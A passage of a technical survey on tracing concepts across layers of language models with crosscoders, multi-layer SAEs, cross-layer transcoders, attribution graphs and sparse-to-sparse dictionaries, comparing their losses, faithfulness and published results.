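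Adding up a feature's norms layer by layer lets us compare a crosscoder's loss fairly with that of separate SAEs. The alternative is to treat all of the feature's directions as one long vector and take its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared norms. Suppose a feature has a norm of 1 at each of four layers. The sum is 4, the same as the total for four separate SAE features with norm 1. The length of the long vector is only 2, so using it as the penalty would favor spreading features over layers and make the comparison unfair.

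The sum also makes layer-specific features easier to find, because every layer with a nonzero norm adds to the penalty. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, describes the same effect in crosscoders trained on two models. Summing the norms produces features with a substantial norm in only one model, while a joint norm does not. Lindsey and colleagues note that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between total L0 and reconstruction error, so it may be preferable when neither layer-specific features nor comparisons with SAEs matter.

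### One crosscoder against 18 separate SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and compared them with sets of 18 SAEs, one per layer. The result depends on what is held equal. When both had the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because it could use one feature where the SAEs needed a copy at each layer.

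With the same training compute, the SAEs reached a lower loss. A crosscoder with 100,000 features needs as much computation per token as 18 SAEs with 100,000 features each, or 1.8 million features in total. The crosscoder used its features more efficiently, but this made up for only part of the extra computation. At large budgets, it needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss as the SAEs.

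That loss measures how sparsely the features describe each layer. For tracing a concept, the number of features needed to describe a token across the whole model matters more, and the crosscoder needed far fewer. A concept that persists through all 18 layers adds 18 to the total L0 of the SAEs but only 1 to that of the crosscoder. Grouping SAE features with similar activations could in principle achieve the same, but Lindsey and colleagues expect differences between training runs to make this hard.

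A crosscoder that encodes all layers together can obscure the order of the model's computations. The feature activation used to rebuild layer 3 may come mostly from layer 15, which the model computes later. Weakly causal crosscoders avoid this by encoding each feature from a single layer and using it to rebuild only that layer and later ones. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, this design needed somewhat less compute than the full crosscoder to reach a given loss, but three to four times as many features. A stricter variant, the cross-layer transcoder, predicts MLP outputs instead of the residual stream.

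They also tried limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss kept improving steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18. If most features had been confined to a few layers, the improvement should have levelled off early.

### Measured rise, decay and drift

The decoder norms show which layers a feature helps reconstruct. Lindsey and colleagues plotted them for 50 randomly chosen features, scaling each curve to a maximum of 1. Most curves peaked at a single layer, and many declined so gradually that the norm stayed substantial at most or all layers.

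A feature's decoder norm may rise gradually across layers because several MLP blocks compute parts of the feature in parallel, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. It may also rise because one block produces the whole feature and the next amplifies it. The norms look the same in both cases.

To measure drift, the researchers compared each feature's decoder directions at different layers and found that drift varied widely. One feature's direction changed at about the same rate as its norm decayed, so it pointed in a different direction by the time it was weak. Another feature's direction stayed fairly stable wherever its norm was appreciable. A third feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

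In a random sample of 36 features, the directions drifted substantially, but most were still much more stable than chance would predict. MLP blocks seem to cause part of the drift. When a feature was present both before and after an MLP block, its two directions were positively correlated on average, but only weakly and with a lot of variation.

The same method can compare depths in different models. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes, and grouped the layers by the features they shared. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The smallest model's middle layers grouped separately from those of the two larger models. Matching layers by relative depth may therefore work worst in the middle of a model. The researchers describe all their crosscoder results as preliminary.

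### Same direction or same inputs

The multi-layer SAE treats features at two layers as the same if they share a direction, whereas the crosscoder does so if they are active on the same inputs, whatever their directions. This explains much of the difference between their results.

Suppose a concept has a strength of 10 and its direction turns by 30 degrees at each layer from layer 5 to layer 8. A multi-layer SAE feature aligned with the concept's direction at layer 5 would score 10, 8.7, 5 and 0 at the four layers. If a feature needs a score of 6 to be among the 32 largest, this one is active only at layers 5 and 6, and a second feature, aligned with the direction at layer 8, is active at layers 7 and 8. A crosscoder can cover all four layers with one feature that has a separate decoder direction for each layer.

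| | Multi-layer SAE | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Activations per token | One for each layer | One for all layers |
| The concept's direction turns | Another feature takes over | The same feature continues |
| Two concepts use the same direction at different depths | One feature may cover both | Separate features |
| Two concepts at different depths always occur on the same tokens | Separate features | One feature may cover both |

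The multi-layer SAE tends to make concepts seem to last for fewer layers than they do, because a feature stops tracking a concept when the concept's direction changes a lot between layers. A crosscoder can make them seem to last for more. For example, sarcastic reviews may use words like "great" and "brilliant" more often than other reviews, so a crosscoder feature for sarcasm could have a nonzero decoder norm at layer 0, before the model has combined any words.

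A crosscoder feature's contribution at layer *l* is its activation times its decoder direction there. The activation is the same for all layers, so the relative strength of the feature's contributions at any two layers is the same on every token. If the model recognises a French text at layer 2 when it contains accents and at layer 6 when it doesn't, a single crosscoder feature can't show the difference. The activations of a multi-layer SAE can show it if the feature's direction is stable enough across layers.

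### Later shared dictionaries

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, tried to get a shared dictionary with fewer parameters than a crosscoder, which needs a full set of weights for every layer. For each token, a small router adds up the vectors from several layers and uses the sum to give each layer a probability. It picks the most probable layer, multiplies that layer's vector by the probability, and passes the result to a single TopK SAE. The router itself adds very few parameters.

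They trained this RouteSAE on the middle half of the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With 64 active features, it had 22.5% more interpretable features than the single-layer baseline SAEs. Its features also scored 22.3% higher when GPT-4o rated a sample of 100 for interpretability. A version without a learned router sometimes produced an even larger number of interpretable features, so part of the gain comes from using several layers. However, its count of interpretable features fell faster as the number of active features increased.

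Shi and colleagues' crosscoder produced only about 200 interpretable features, against more than 4,000 for RouteSAE. This is weak evidence about crosscoders in general, because the researchers had no official code and suspect that the activation threshold they used for every method was too high for the crosscoder. They also acknowledge that RouteSAE is not yet well suited to finding features that span layers. It encodes only one layer per token, so it can't show whether a feature persists across layers on that token.

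The method in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) maps each token's vector at a lower layer to one vector from a learned list, called a codebook, instead of representing it as a sparse sum. A small transformer then predicts the vectors at a higher layer from the chosen codebook vectors and the original lower-layer vectors. The layer pairs included 8 and 12 in BERT and 28 and 32 in Llama-2-7B.

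One test of the codebook removed the direction chosen for a sentence's most important token and measured how much a probe's accuracy dropped. The cross-layer method caused the largest drop in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, more often than any of the four alternatives. The results varied greatly between models. On movie reviews in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, accuracy fell by 93%, but the same method trained on one layer caused almost the same drop. In Llama-2-7B, the cross-layer method did not cause the largest drop on any dataset.

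A single codebook entry per token is easy to read, but a French sentence about a bridge has at least two concepts that we might want to trace separately. The codebook also connects only two layers, so following a concept through the model would again require matching entries from one pair of layers to the next.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses a different weakness. A crosscoder shows that a feature is present at layers 3 and 4, but not how the model gets from one layer to the other. If each MLP neuron responded to only one feature at a time, we could follow each feature through the block separately. But in ordinary crosscoders on a small model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron.

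The paper therefore adds a training penalty on the input from all the other features. This raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction, and to 80% with a reconstruction error about 20% higher. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron on each token in the second layer preserved 63% of the full feature set's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. However, the full set's performance score, where 1 would match the original model, fell steeply with depth, from more than 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

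### Public dictionaries that cover several layers

Few of these dictionaries are available for download. The largest collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Lawson and colleagues have also released their models.

| Set | Language models | Layers | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 crosscoders | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Four, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of depth | 64K to 1M |
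| Gemma Scope 2 cross-layer transcoders | Gemma 3 270M and 1B | All | 256K and 512K |
| Multi-layer SAEs | Pythia 70M to 1.4B, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B | All | Usually 64 times the vector's dimension |

The Gemma crosscoders have a target L0 of 50 or 150 and are available for both the base and the instruction-tuned models. The weights are on Hugging Face, where pages such as Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* describe a separate folder for crosscoders.

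McDougall and colleagues initialized the multi-layer dictionaries with SAEs they had already trained on single layers. Simply combining these SAEs gave many redundant features, because SAEs at different layers had learned more or less the same concepts. The researchers therefore went through the SAEs from the earliest layer upwards. For each feature they selected, they excluded the later features whose encoder rows had the largest dot product with its decoder direction. Laptev and colleagues used the same decoder–encoder product to compare features, but after training instead of before it.

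The crosscoders are weakly causal, so each feature has an encoder at only one of the four layers. In the 27B model, these layers are 16, 31, 40 and 53. If a concept first becomes separable at layer 20, the crosscoder can represent it only from layer 31 onwards. A finer trace of Gemma 3 requires combining the crosscoder with the SAEs that Gemma Scope 2 provides for every layer.

### Reading one concept's depth profile

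A feature's depth profile is the list of its decoder norms, one per layer. Some evidence that such norms are informative comes from *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), which describes crosscoders trained on snapshots of a model from different stages of its training and reports that decoder norms can serve as proxies for how far a feature has developed.

To get a profile for French, we score the crosscoder's features on the contrast set, as with an ordinary SAE. We take the best feature's decoder norms and divide each by the typical length of the residual stream vectors at that layer. The division matters because McDougall and colleagues normalised each layer separately during training, then rescaled the weights to work on the model's original vectors. Suppose the norms at four layers are 20, 40, 60 and 30, and the typical vector lengths are 100, 200, 400 and 600.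 The raw norms peak at the third layer, but the corrected values are 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, so the feature is strongest at the first two layers and then fades.

If the dictionary splits the concept among several features, adding up their norms would overstate its strength, because their directions may partly cancel. It is better to add the vectors first:

$$v^l = \sum_{i \in G} \bar{f}_i\,W_{\text{dec},i}^l$$

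Here *G* is the group of features and $\bar{f}_i$ is the average activation of feature *i* on the texts with the concept. The length of $v^l$ divided by the typical vector length is the group's profile. The cosine between $v^l$ and $v^{l+1}$ measures how much the direction changes between neighbouring layers, which the profile doesn't show.

### What a profile can hide

The penalty on decoder norms can distort a profile. Suppose the concept contributes a vector of length *s* at some layer and the feature's activation is 1. Training then minimises $(s - n)^2 + \lambda n$ over the decoder norm *n*, which gives $n = s - \lambda/2$, or 0 if *s* is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, true lengths of 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.8 become norms of 4, 2, 0.5 and 0. The decay looks steeper than it is, and the concept seems absent from the last layer. Dictionaries that control sparsity by limiting the number of active features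 don't shrink norms in this way.

A high norm can mislead too. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured how many layers a crosscoder feature really depends on. They compared two versions of the same score:

$$c = \frac{\sum_l N_l}{\max_l N_l}$$

If $N_l$ is the decoder norm at layer *l*, the score measures how evenly the norms are spread. If $N_l$ is the relative change in the feature's activation when the vector at layer *l* is set to zero, the score measures how many layers the activation depends on. With eight layers, both scores range from 1 to 8. For crosscoders on Pythia-410M, the average score was above 7 for the norms but only about 2 for the activations. A feature could therefore have nearly equal decoder norms at all eight layers while its activation came from only two of them.

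The feature may still be present in the other six layers. A weakly causal crosscoder encodes each feature from a single layer by design, so its features would all score 1 on the activation measure even if the concept persisted to the end of the model. But a flat profile of decoder norms doesn't give independent evidence from each layer, because the decoder may have learned what the other layers' vectors usually look like when the feature is active. Demou and colleagues' norms may also have been spread so evenly because their training loss, unlike that of Lindsey and colleagues, doesn't penalize decoder norms.

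The proposed fix, "fmxcoder", builds each feature's weights at all layers from a small set of shared patterns. During training, it also hides each layer's vector with a probability of 5% but still has to reconstruct it, which penalises features that depend on a single layer. Together, the two changes roughly doubled the activation score. On Gemma 2 2B, high-scoring features responded to groups such as US states and cities, or words for regret and failure, while low-scoring features responded to digits or closing brackets.

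The researchers also tested how well features detect concepts such as a text's language or topic. These are the average F1 scores, in percent, over six classification tasks:

| Model | Single-layer SAE | Crosscoder | fmxcoder, no hidden layers | fmxcoder, hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
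| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

On three of the four models, the ordinary crosscoder's features were much worse than an SAE's, so a concept that is easy to find in an SAE may lack a good feature in a crosscoder. The fmxcoder did better than both, but its version without hidden layers had the highest F1 scores, even though that version's features depended on about as few layers as the crosscoder's. So depending on more layers doesn't by itself make a feature better at detecting a concept. Each figure comes from a single training run, and all the dictionaries cover only eight layers from the middle of each model.

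To test whether a norm in the profile reflects the concept at that layer, we take the dot product of the layer's own vectors with the feature's decoder direction there for each text in the contrast set, and compute the AUROC. Because the test uses only one layer's vectors, a feature can't score well at layer 20 just because its encoder detects French at layer 10. If the norm is high but the AUROC is near 0.5, the test gives no evidence that the concept is present at that layer. A probe can then show whether the layer represents the concept in another direction.

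## Dictionaries trained to link one layer to the next

A crosscoder can give a concept the same feature index at several layers, but it doesn't show which earlier features produced it. Matching the weights of separate SAEs doesn't show this either, because those weights contain no information about the MLP block between two layers. Transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and sparse-to-sparse feature learning address this by training a dictionary to predict later activations in the model, so that its weights describe a step of the computation. A dictionary can still predict accurately without computing the result the way the model does, and much of the debate about these dictionaries is over how often that happens.

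### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but its training target is an MLP block's output instead of the vector it receives. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1, \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

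where *f* is the list of feature activations computed from the block's input *x*.

Suppose one SAE has a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP block, and another SAE has a related feature after it. The first feature influences the second through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Ablating the surname feature on one text shows its effect only on that text. On other texts, English surnames might also activate the later feature, or Polish surnames might not. A transcoder replaces the neurons with a few active features, and the only nonlinear step left is computing each feature's activation.

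The path between two transcoder features on the same token is then the residual stream. As with SAE features, the earlier feature adds its activation times the decoder–encoder product to the later feature's raw score. Only the activation depends on the text. With transcoders in place of the MLP blocks, a route through an MLP block becomes a chain of such products. Routes through attention also depend on how strongly one token attends to another in the text.

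Dunefsky and colleagues find what activates a feature by computing the contributions of all earlier features and attention heads, keeping the largest, and repeating this for each one kept. They can also multiply a feature's encoder row by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which shows which tokens would directly activate the feature without running the model on any text. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP block, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

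Changing the target did not seem to make the features harder to understand. The researchers inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to show that either kind is easier to interpret.

Training a separate transcoder for each layer still gives each layer its own list of features, so a persistent concept needs a new feature every time an MLP block strengthens it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used one transcoder per layer on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a path of length seven made up entirely of features for Copenhagen.

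### One starting layer for each feature

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic shortened such paths with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature has an encoder at one layer and a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP block, then

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

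The predicted MLP output at layer 10 is therefore a sum of contributions from features that start at layers up to and including 10. Training covers all layers at once and minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\,a_i^\ell\right)$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is all of feature *i*'s decoder directions joined into one long vector. The constants λ and *c* control how strongly training favours sparsity.

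Suppose an MLP block at layer 3 detects French, and the blocks at layers 4 and 5 strengthen the signal in response. Separate transcoders would have a French feature at each of the three layers, but a CLT can have a single feature that starts at layer 3 and has decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5. If the feature has an activation of 1 and its decoder vectors point in the same direction with lengths of 4, 3 and 2, the MLP blocks add 4, 3 and 2 units of French, and the residual stream contains 4, 7 and 9 units after the three layers. A CLT's decoder norms reflect where the MLP blocks add to a concept, whereas a residual stream crosscoder's norms reflect how much of it is present.

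In the Copenhagen example, the CLT reduced the chain of seven to features at layer 1. For a prompt of this kind, the average path from the input tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, and a feature missing from one dictionary is less likely to break them. But training takes more compute, since the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. A 36-layer model needs 666 decoder matrices, where separate transcoders need 36. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open-source library for training CLTs and building graphs from them.

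### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a model's next token on one prompt, and how. Ameisen and colleagues first tried replacing all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with a CLT. On a set of prompts that the original model completed correctly but not too confidently, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. This is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so they correct the replacement separately for each prompt. The procedure has five steps:

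1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, the scaling factors of its normalisation steps, and the difference between each MLP output and the CLT's prediction.
2. Create a node for each input token, each active feature on each token, each of these differences (an error node), and the most likely next tokens.
3. Connect every pair of nodes by an edge with weight $a_s\,w_{s \to t}$. Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from its decoder directions to the target's encoder, including routes through attention.
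4. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. Group features that play the same role, by hand.

Because the attention patterns and scaling factors are fixed, a feature's raw score is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases or contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered here. Similar paths led from "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters A and G.

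Links that hold for all texts are harder to read than links on one prompt. For two CLT features, the weight $V_{ij}$ that doesn't depend on the text is the dot product of the later feature's encoder row with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder directions for the layers in between. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large $V_{ij}$. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by weighting each link by how strongly the earlier feature is active when the later one is:

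$$V_{ij}^{\text{weighted}} = \frac{E[a_j\,a_i]}{E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

With the correction, a link of 2 between features that never occur together becomes 0, while a link of 0.1 from a feature whose weighted average activation is 30 becomes 3. However, the correction can give a large weight to a tiny link between features that often occur together, and it works poorly for features that suppress one another.

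Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the computation. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, if attention copies information about French from an earlier sentence, a graph can show the route but not why the model attended to that sentence.

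### The objection that CLTs skip real steps

A feature that starts early and contributes to many later layers may represent one persistent concept, or it may be a shortcut past a computation that the model carries out in several steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the usual sparsity penalties favour such shortcuts, and demonstrates one in a small network with hand-set weights, so its computation was known.

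The network has four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either 1 or −1, and computes whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. Four first-layer neurons check the two pairs, and one second-layer neuron combines their results. A CLT trained on this network predicted both layers perfectly but had no active features at the second layer. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. A graph built from this CLT would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, although the real network can't compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. Separate transcoders did recover the second step.

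The penalty favors the shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined across layers. Suppose that $c\,\lVert W \rVert\,a$ is 2 for a feature that contributes to one layer, so that its penalty is λ tanh 2, or 0.96λ. If the feature contributes equally to a second layer, the joined vector grows by a factor of √2 and the penalty rises only to 0.99λ. Adding a separate feature at the second layer instead would bring the total to 1.93λ. This advantage is offset to some degree in larger models, because a lookup table needs a feature for every combination of inputs it covers. The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so its table needs few features.

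The researchers also compared the two kinds of dictionary in real models. In GPT-2 small, a CLT had more than three times as many active features at layer 0 as at later layers, while separate transcoders trained together had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the predicted token came from features at layers 0 and 1, while the separate transcoders' contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers. The Gemma comparison is less controlled because the two dictionaries came from different teams.

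Their case study uses a passage of the MIT software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In separate transcoders, one group of late-layer features promoted "sell" and related words, and another was active on lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing their contribution made the model predict "selling", and a similar intervention worked on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features. Its graph led almost directly from the first two layers to "sell", which looks like pure memorisation, whereas the graph from the separate transcoders looks like general grammar with a memorised correction.

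This case is stronger evidence that the CLT lacks a useful feature than that its account of the licence is wrong. Nobody knows how Gemma computes this word, and the separate transcoders could have introduced an intermediate step that the model doesn't use. The steering result makes such an error less likely, because the verb features had the expected effect outside the memorised text.

Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged this risk in an example. In the graph from separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The CLT graph does not show this reinforcement, so it is unfaithful to the extent that the model works this way.

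Later evidence suggests that the shift towards early layers is not always so extreme. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B with a total of 360 active features per token, and the division among layers was learned during training. An equal division would give each layer 10. Layer 16 received the most, 14.4, and for layers 5 to 27 the number of features closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct (a correlation of 0.85). But layer 3 received 13.8, more than its difficulty would predict, and the last layer received only 0.9 because features from earlier layers already helped reconstruct its output. The incentive to use early layers therefore appears in Qwen too, but it did not move most of the features there.

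One proposed remedy is to penalise the decoder norm at each layer separately, as Anthropic's crosscoders do. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, this made little difference to the spread of active features. Another proposed remedy is to let each feature contribute only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

### What to check in a graph

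Two common scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the input tokens through features alone. The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' CLT had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for separate transcoders. The two completeness scores were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

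A low score is a reason to distrust a graph, but a graph with a high score can still contain shortcuts. The CLT in the toy network predicted every output perfectly, so its graph would have no error and would score 1 on both measures despite missing a step. Zhuo and colleagues' method scored higher than a CLT with a fixed number of features per layer (0.617 against 0.577 for replacement). This shows that their method leaves less unexplained, but not that its features follow the model's own steps.

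A more direct check is to look for steps the graph omits. If a graph goes from French words at layer 1 straight to a French output at layer 20, we can train probes for plausible intermediate concepts at the layers between. We can also check whether the CLT has almost no active features at a layer whose MLP block matters to the answer, as happened in the toy network.

Comparing the graph with one from separate transcoders can also help, but separate transcoders can learn mechanisms the network doesn't use, too. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. The same input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training examples. A transcoder learned a feature for that specific input because one active feature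 has a lower sparsity penalty than three, although the network didn't treat the input differently from any other.

Penalizing the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's Jacobian removed the invented feature. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change in each input would change each output. Matching it makes the transcoder accurate on nearby inputs too, although Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in models that use superposition.

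Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used the Jacobian as a test instead. Across 13 public transcoders, they found "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. These features match the MLP block's Jacobian much better than the other features do. They typically account for about half of all feature activations in late layers but are rare in early layers.

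Neuron features are also more likely to reappear when the training seed changes. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, roughly 94% of neuron features had a close match in a second run, compared with about 9% of other features. With a million features, the shares were about 91% and 1%. However, the other features were so much more numerous at the larger size that they made up slightly more than half of those that reappeared. A French feature that matches no neuron may therefore still be real, but the case for it is stronger if it also appears in a second training run.

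### Sparse-to-sparse feature learning

Transcoders learn to predict dense vectors, and the links between their features can be computed from the weights. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) instead made the next layer's feature activations the training target. Their method, S2S, gives each layer a TopK dictionary that takes the residual stream entering the layer and predicts the residual stream leaving it, so it has to model attention as well as the MLP block, while an ordinary transcoder models only the MLP block.

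Training has two phases. In the first, every dictionary keeps 64 features active. Each learns to predict the next residual stream vector, except the last, which learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities. In the second phase, the number of active features falls to 32 and training runs backwards through the model, one layer at a time. The last dictionary again learns to match the output probabilities. The one before it then learns to predict the last dictionary's feature activations, and so on down to the first layer.

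At each step, the dictionary at layer *t* encodes the vector $h^{(t)}$ and decodes it into a predicted vector $\hat{h}^{(t+1)}$. The next layer's encoder, which no longer changes, turns this prediction into feature activations $\hat{z}^{(t+1)}$. Training compares them with the activations $z^{(t+1)}$ that the same encoder computes from the model's real vector:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \lVert \hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \rVert^2$$

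The dictionaries are trained from the output backwards because each one needs a finished target, and this order lets information about what affects the output reach earlier layers. In GPT-2 Large, steering shifted the sentiment of generated text by 0.197 with this order and by 0.174 with forward training. Skipping the first phase of training reduced the shift to 0.157.

### What the Top-5 ratio measures

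Kaneko and colleagues measure how clearly features correspond using the matrix of decoder–encoder products between neighbouring layers. Each column contains one feature's links to every feature at the next layer. The Top-5 ratio is the share of the column's total absolute weight that belongs to its five largest entries, averaged over all features and pairs of neighbouring layers. If the five largest links are 3, 2, −1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the absolute values of the others add up to 3, the ratio is 7/10. GPT-2 Large's dictionaries have 20,480 features per layer, so a column with equal links would have a ratio of about 0.0002.

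These results are for GPT-2 Large. The end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the model's output. Predictability measures how well a linear map predicts the next layer's raw scores from the current layer's, with 1 as the maximum. The last two columns come from the steering and ablation tests described below.

| Method | Top-5 ratio | Predictability | Sentiment shift | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
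| Separate SAEs | 0.231 | 0.313 | 0.146 | 0.089 |
| Shared encoder | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.133 | 0.079 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.327 | 0.345 | 0.174 | 0.191 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.424 | 0.178 | 0.175 |
| S2S | 0.545 | 0.600 | 0.197 | 0.229 |

The Top-5 ratio partly measures what S2S is trained to do. S2S trains each decoder so that the next encoder can recover a small set of activations from the decoder's output, and strong links to a few features are a natural way to achieve this. A high ratio shows that training worked as intended, but the other methods were not trained for this.

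Kaneko and colleagues' controls show that the Top-5 ratio proves little by itself. They trained a dictionary with a direct, unrestricted map from one layer's activations to the next. Averaged over eight models, its Top-5 ratio was 0.766, higher than S2S's 0.537. But its predictability was only 0.309, slightly below the 0.323 that came from reusing the current layer's vector as the prediction. S2S reached 0.587, so its advantage on this measure can't come only from the residual stream changing slowly. Another control had the same first phase and the same amount of further training as S2S, but kept predicting dense vectors. Its Top-5 ratio in GPT-2 Large was 0.314, which shows that the gain came from the sparse target and not from the extra training.

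The steering and ablation tests don't depend on the links' weights. For steering, the researchers found the average difference in feature activations between, for example, positive and negative sentences, and added it at every layer while the model generated text. They adjusted the strength so that every method changed the model's output probabilities by the same amount. S2S had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and significantly beat every alternative in 12. For ablation, they removed the most active features at one layer at a time and measured how much further the output moved from the original. In GPT-2 Large, removing S2S's top features had 1.52 times the effect of removing other active features of similar strength, compared with 1.37 times for the end-to-end SAE.

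These results show that S2S's features affect the output, which the Top-5 ratio can't show. But they don't test the links between features, because steering changes all the layers at once and the ablation test measures the output instead of the linked feature at the next layer. Testing a particular link would require removing one feature and checking whether the feature linked to it at the next layer weakens, as Laptev and colleagues did for matched SAE features.

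### Four kinds of chain

Following the strongest link from each feature gives a chain. Kaneko and colleagues describe several from GPT-2 Large, with the share of a feature's total link weight that goes to its successor:

| What happened | Feature | Share of link weight |
|---|---|---|
| Persisted | Positive evaluations such as "excellent performance", from feature 18,342 at layer 14 to feature 6,118 at layer 17 | 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27 at successive steps |
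| Split | Speech, into what someone said and who said it | 0.22 and 0.18 |
| Merged | Two features for attributing speech, into one | 0.19 and 0.21 |
| Faded | Local sentence structure | From 0.17 down to 0.07 |

Even the persistent feature has more than two thirds of its link weight on features other than its successor, so "successor" means the strongest of many links. Over 20 chains, the strongest S2S link averaged 0.24 to 0.28 at each of four steps, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for the end-to-end SAE. In a check on 50 features per method, one language model described the features and another judged whether linked features represented the same concept. It judged that 72% of S2S's pairs did, compared with 48% of the end-to-end SAE's and 2% of random pairs. This is better evidence for the links than their weights are, but the sample is small and the judge saw only descriptions.

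The sign of each link in a chain also needs checking, because the ratio uses absolute values and a feature can't be the continuation of one that suppresses it. Training each layer to anticipate the next can also make a chain seem to start too early. If the model first computes a concept at layer 15, the dictionary at layer 14 may learn a feature for the clues that lead to it. A probe on the residual stream entering layer 14 can show whether the concept is separable there.

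### Why a shared index is not a match

The shared encoder in the table is an SAE variant with the same encoder at every layer and a separate decoder for each. Feature 7 therefore has the same encoder row and the same index at every layer. This design had the lowest Top-5 ratio and predictability, and its features did worst in the steering and ablation tests, which suggests that inconsistent numbering is not the main obstacle to tracing a concept.

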